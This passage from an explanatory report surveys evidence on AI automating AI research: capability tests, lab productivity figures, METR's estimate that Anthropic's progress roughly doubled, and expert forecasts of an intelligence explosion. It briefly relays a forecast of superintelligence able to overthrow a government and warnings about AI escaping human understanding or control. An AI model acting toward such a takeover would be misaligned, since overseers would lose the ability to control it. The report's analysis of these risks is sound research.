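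### Why the results differ

The three tests differ in the task, the feedback and the models:

| Test | Task | Feedback during the work | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments for a set problem | An exact score | 20 models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question and write a paper | Written reviews from AI systems | Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.6 Sol as a check | Both papers rejected |
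| Zhong and colleagues | Write a research proposal | No experimental results | Six models, mostly small | 18 percent of the human level in matching ideas |

The type of task probably explains most of the difference between the first two results. With a fixed score, a model can always check whether its last experiment helped. On an open question, it has to decide what would count as an answer, which data would be convincing and when to give up. Withholding the score roughly halved efficiency in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, but the models still had a defined problem to solve and could rely on there being a definite score.

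Differences in how the work is judged add to the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn's scores rise with every small improvement, but a badly chosen dataset makes for a bad paper even if the engineering is excellent. As with the 20-step answers discussed earlier, a few weak steps can spoil the whole. A modest gain in the AI's judgement could therefore turn a series of rejections into acceptances fairly suddenly.

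Anthropic's experiments follow the same pattern. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, when asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, a team of agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

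Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. It had Claude models suggest a next step at 129 moments in real research sessions when the human researcher had gone off course. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

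The remaining disagreement is about how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research. Anthropic argues that new paradigms arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, Jaffe and Sherburn's test is the better guide to the next few years, and the weakness seen in the rejected papers would matter mainly once incremental improvements become scarce.

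### How much of the work AI does

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, according to Anthropic. The company's typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The second figure makes the first less impressive as a measure of speed. Even if Claude had replaced everything that engineers used to write, seven-eighths of the new code would be extra. Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and reviewing so much code has become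 a bottleneck.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more relevant statistic, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. By the company's count, the share that Claude did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This means that people now delegate whole pieces of research to Claude.

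The 26 percent figure still doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose people do 100 units of work, and AI adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done. AI then does 26 percent of all the work, but the original 100 units take as long as before. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work done with Claude's help was additional in this way. At the other extreme, if AI instantly did 26 percent of the work that people used to do, all the work would get done about 35 percent faster. AI also helps with the work that people still lead, so the total effect could be larger, but the 26 percent figure isn't enough to work out how much larger.

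### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025. One team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues, apparently because agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting.

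Most of these figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much running time as one that spends a day solving the problem. OpenAI's supply of chips also grew a lot over the same period, which could explain part of the rise in experiments. The company doesn't expect the overall pace of research to increase as fast as these figures.

OpenAI's data on supervision are more informative. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. These findings fit well with the shadow evaluations, since OpenAI's agents do a lot of engineering while people choose the direction and correct mistakes.

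### Productivity studies

Cunningham and colleagues took their fourfold productivity estimate from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report as weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Controlled experiments should be more reliable, because researchers can decide at random which tasks a person does with AI. In METR's first such experiment, AI tools from early 2025 slowed software developers down. Newer tools probably speed them up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but the method has become hard to use. Some developers no longer want to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others hold back the tasks on which they expect it to help most. METR (2026) therefore thinks its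 newer estimate of the speedup is probably too low. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150, which may have put off some of the developers it most needed.

Time saved can also differ from value gained. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of two working days. She does that task 16 times as fast, but if she would never have spent two days on it, the chart may be worth much less to her than two days of other work. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much time they saved.

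Estimates differ enormously on how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which Redwood Research interprets as staff working about 40 times as fast. Given this range, even a perfect measurement of staff productivity would leave the speed of AI progress very uncertain.

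### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the models themselves avoids that conversion. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models using about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at the company from August to October 2026 and interviewed around 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure depends heavily on the choice of comparison, since other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4.

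METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If AI caused 80 percent of a 90 percent increase, it raised the pace of progress by about 70 percent, or by about a third using the lower figure of 1.4. Either effect would be substantial. This is the best outside estimate so far, but it covers only well-specified tasks.

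Anthropic's own account was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically trivial, but it could matter if a company's safety commitments depend on whether the figure passes a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but that they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

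The acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's speed-up so far is therefore mostly the kind that comes before full automation in the automation models, when the pace of research still depends on people.

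*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives the trend in Anthropic's pretraining error. OpenAI's chief scientist had published OpenAI's trend a month earlier. The newer record could help show which kind of research AI is speeding up, because pretraining error doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If AI is mostly speeding up work on reinforcement learning, general ability should rise faster than before while pretraining error keeps to its old trend. If AI is also finding better ways to pretrain, general ability should rise faster and pretraining error should fall faster, after allowing for any growth in computing power.

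## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

METR measured Anthropic's pace while people still ran the research. Nobody can yet measure what will happen once machines run it, so we have only forecasts, some of which are now old enough to score.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The median expert surveyed in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts then asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, including some about what would happen after it arrived.

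*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15 percent of those contacted. It defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 300 respondents read an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct.

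Two other groups of about the same size gave probabilities for what would follow high-level machine intelligence:

| Median probability | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

So the typical researcher expected a great acceleration eventually, but probably not at once. Between 2016 and 2023 these medians stayed the same, except for the last, which rose from 50 to 60 percent. In that time, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task moved from 2061 to 2047. The arrival of ChatGPT seems to have changed their minds about when AI would reach human level, but not about how suddenly progress would accelerate afterward.

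The two years in these questions begin only when machines can do everything. A feedback loop needs machines that can do AI research, which may come long before then, so much of the acceleration could be over before the two years begin. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about automating every occupation, that date was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

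Another answer in the survey counts somewhat against an explosion. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving researchers' effort would have mattered least, along with halving progress in algorithms, and that halving the fall in computing costs would have mattered most. If they are right, a huge automated workforce on a fixed stock of chips might achieve less than its size suggests. (Halving a workforce is a poor guide to multiplying it by a thousand, though.)

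Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. The constraint they mentioned most often was computing power. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics were more likely to think it needed a conceptual breakthrough.

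Both groups have reasons to be biased. Company researchers see the newest models, but believers are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. An academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one participant put it. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many hold each view.

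In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned of a real risk that AI's abilities could accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control them. They also said it is hard to predict how much acceleration automated research would bring.

### Why today's forecasts differ

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently switched sides in this disagreement. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human experts, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

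Patel points mainly to the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, and argues that AI research suits these systems even better. Mathematicians want to understand why a conjecture is true as well as to see it settled, whereas AI companies want recipes that train better models and care much less about why they work. Systems that are persistent and know neighbouring fields well might therefore make a lot of progress in AI research. Patel relays the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers already knew that attention, its central component, was useful.

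This is a good argument for expecting rapid gains from known ideas, and it fits Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that the most efficient attempts mostly combined published methods. But picking out the parts of the transformer in 2015, from all the other possible combinations, would have been harder than recognizing in hindsight that they were available. Checking a training recipe at scale is also much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. Patel's claim is also narrower than it may sound, since *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still holds that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs.

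In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the same chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil mainly doubts whether better software could keep speeding up research through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to disappear quickly after that. They disagree about r and the computing bottleneck, and the published estimates of both are too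 uncertain to rule out either forecast.

Paul Christiano, who argued that a slightly worse AI would come first, now has one of the shortest forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of it as a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. This is consistent with Christiano's older argument, because progress can pass through every intermediate stage very fast.

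### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have also built a simulation, the AI Futures Model. In the model, once AI has fully automated coding, the speed of further progress depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. They use the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's boost to research take less time than the last.

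Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's assumption about taste with their own measurement. His settings from August 2026 imply that taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their tests, the efficiency of models at choosing experiments had doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. They ran 10,000 simulations:

| Output of the model | Kokotajlo's settings | With the measured trend |
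|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

The change in results is large, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The 95 percent interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure. A doubling took 15.7 points before December 2025, and the calculation assumes that the newer, faster trend will last. It also assumes that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test give some reason to doubt this. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves call the results naive extrapolations.

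In their other calculation, fully automated research would probably pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, but this result depends on how much of the work people still do. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress in algorithms would sustain itself only in the upper half of the plausible range. If experiments also took more than about 30 percent of spending, it would not sustain itself at all.

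Forecasters who share a model can still disagree. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation as 2029, with about one more year to superintelligence, and Lifland's as the early 2030s, with about two more years. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier by a year or more.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

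| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
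| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so most people underestimated the results by even more. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

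Other forecasts from the same period did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people to predict AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The median for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was too high, at 88 percent against an actual 81. We would expect errors in both directions from people who had roughly the right trend.

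*AI 2027*, which describes an intelligence explosion during 2027, has by contrast predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that its quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 percent. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, but AI's boost to software research, the measure closest to the feedback loop, was behind it, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

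Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers to forecast 32 AI milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk magazine, checked the forecasts after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall.

### A steep trend can look like a break

A forecaster can miss badly even when progress is steady. Suppose a model scores 10 percent on a test, and a forecaster expects its odds of success to double every eight months. The forecast for 16 months later is 31 percent. If the odds actually double every four months, the score will be 64 percent. The whole error comes from misjudging a steady rate.

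Todd explains the misses in a similar way. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. One mistake about the trend will produce misses on many tests, so a long list of misses is weaker evidence than it appears.

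Forecasters missed by far more in mathematics, and that miss needs a different explanation. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. A year later, with the solution less than two years away, the median date had moved from about 2050 to about 2054. A 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute came closer, but its experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave such a solution about an 81 percent chance or better by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

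Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance by December 2027, partly because of an expected large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. That gap turned out to be small. When people expect a barrier and there isn't one, progress seems to jump even if the systems kept improving at the same rate. The surprise should make us less confident about other supposed barriers, such as the creativity AI research is said to require, but it isn't evidence that AI progress speeds itself up.

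### Testing forecasts of an explosion

None of the main questions about an explosion has been answered yet. AI Impacts' questions apply only after machines can do every task. Christiano's one-year forecast can be checked in November 2027, and the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo at the end of 2028.

One bet between the two sides of the older debate has been settled. Around the time of their 2021 discussion, Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. That favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, so someone who had trusted both equally would now give his general outlook about a two-in-three chance of being right. But the bet tested the speed of progress rather than its suddenness. Patel recounts that models could not reliably add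 four-digit numbers in 2023, could solve hardly any competition problems in 2024, and won gold in 2025. That progress was very fast, but it had intermediate steps.

Even the end of 2028 may not do much to settle which forecaster is better. Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that no explosion would happen by then, and Kokotajlo gave somewhat under 50 percent. If none happens, the result will favour Erdil by less than two to one, unless Kokotajlo's figure was about 40 percent or lower. Reaching odds of a hundred to one in favour of either forecaster would take about ten independent questions with a ratio of 1.6 each, and questions about AI are rarely independent.

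Shorter-term questions about pace would help more. Forecasters could predict how many points the best score on Epoch AI's index will gain in each of the next four quarters, whether any single release will be more than a year ahead of the trend line, or whether METR's next assessment of a company will find a speed-up greater than 1.9. Someone who expects an explosion would predict gains that grow each quarter, while someone who expects a steep but steady trend would predict equal gains. Everyone would have to agree on the measure and the trend line in advance.

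Forecasts should also state their uncertainty accurately. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, and Carlini found similar overconfidence on all the others. Scoring the whole range would penalise overconfidence that a single best guess hides.

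The 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named some of the evidence that would change their minds, such as AI that makes researchers ten times as productive or handles 40-hour tasks. Interviewing them again as AI reaches these milestones would be an easy way to find out whether their views change.
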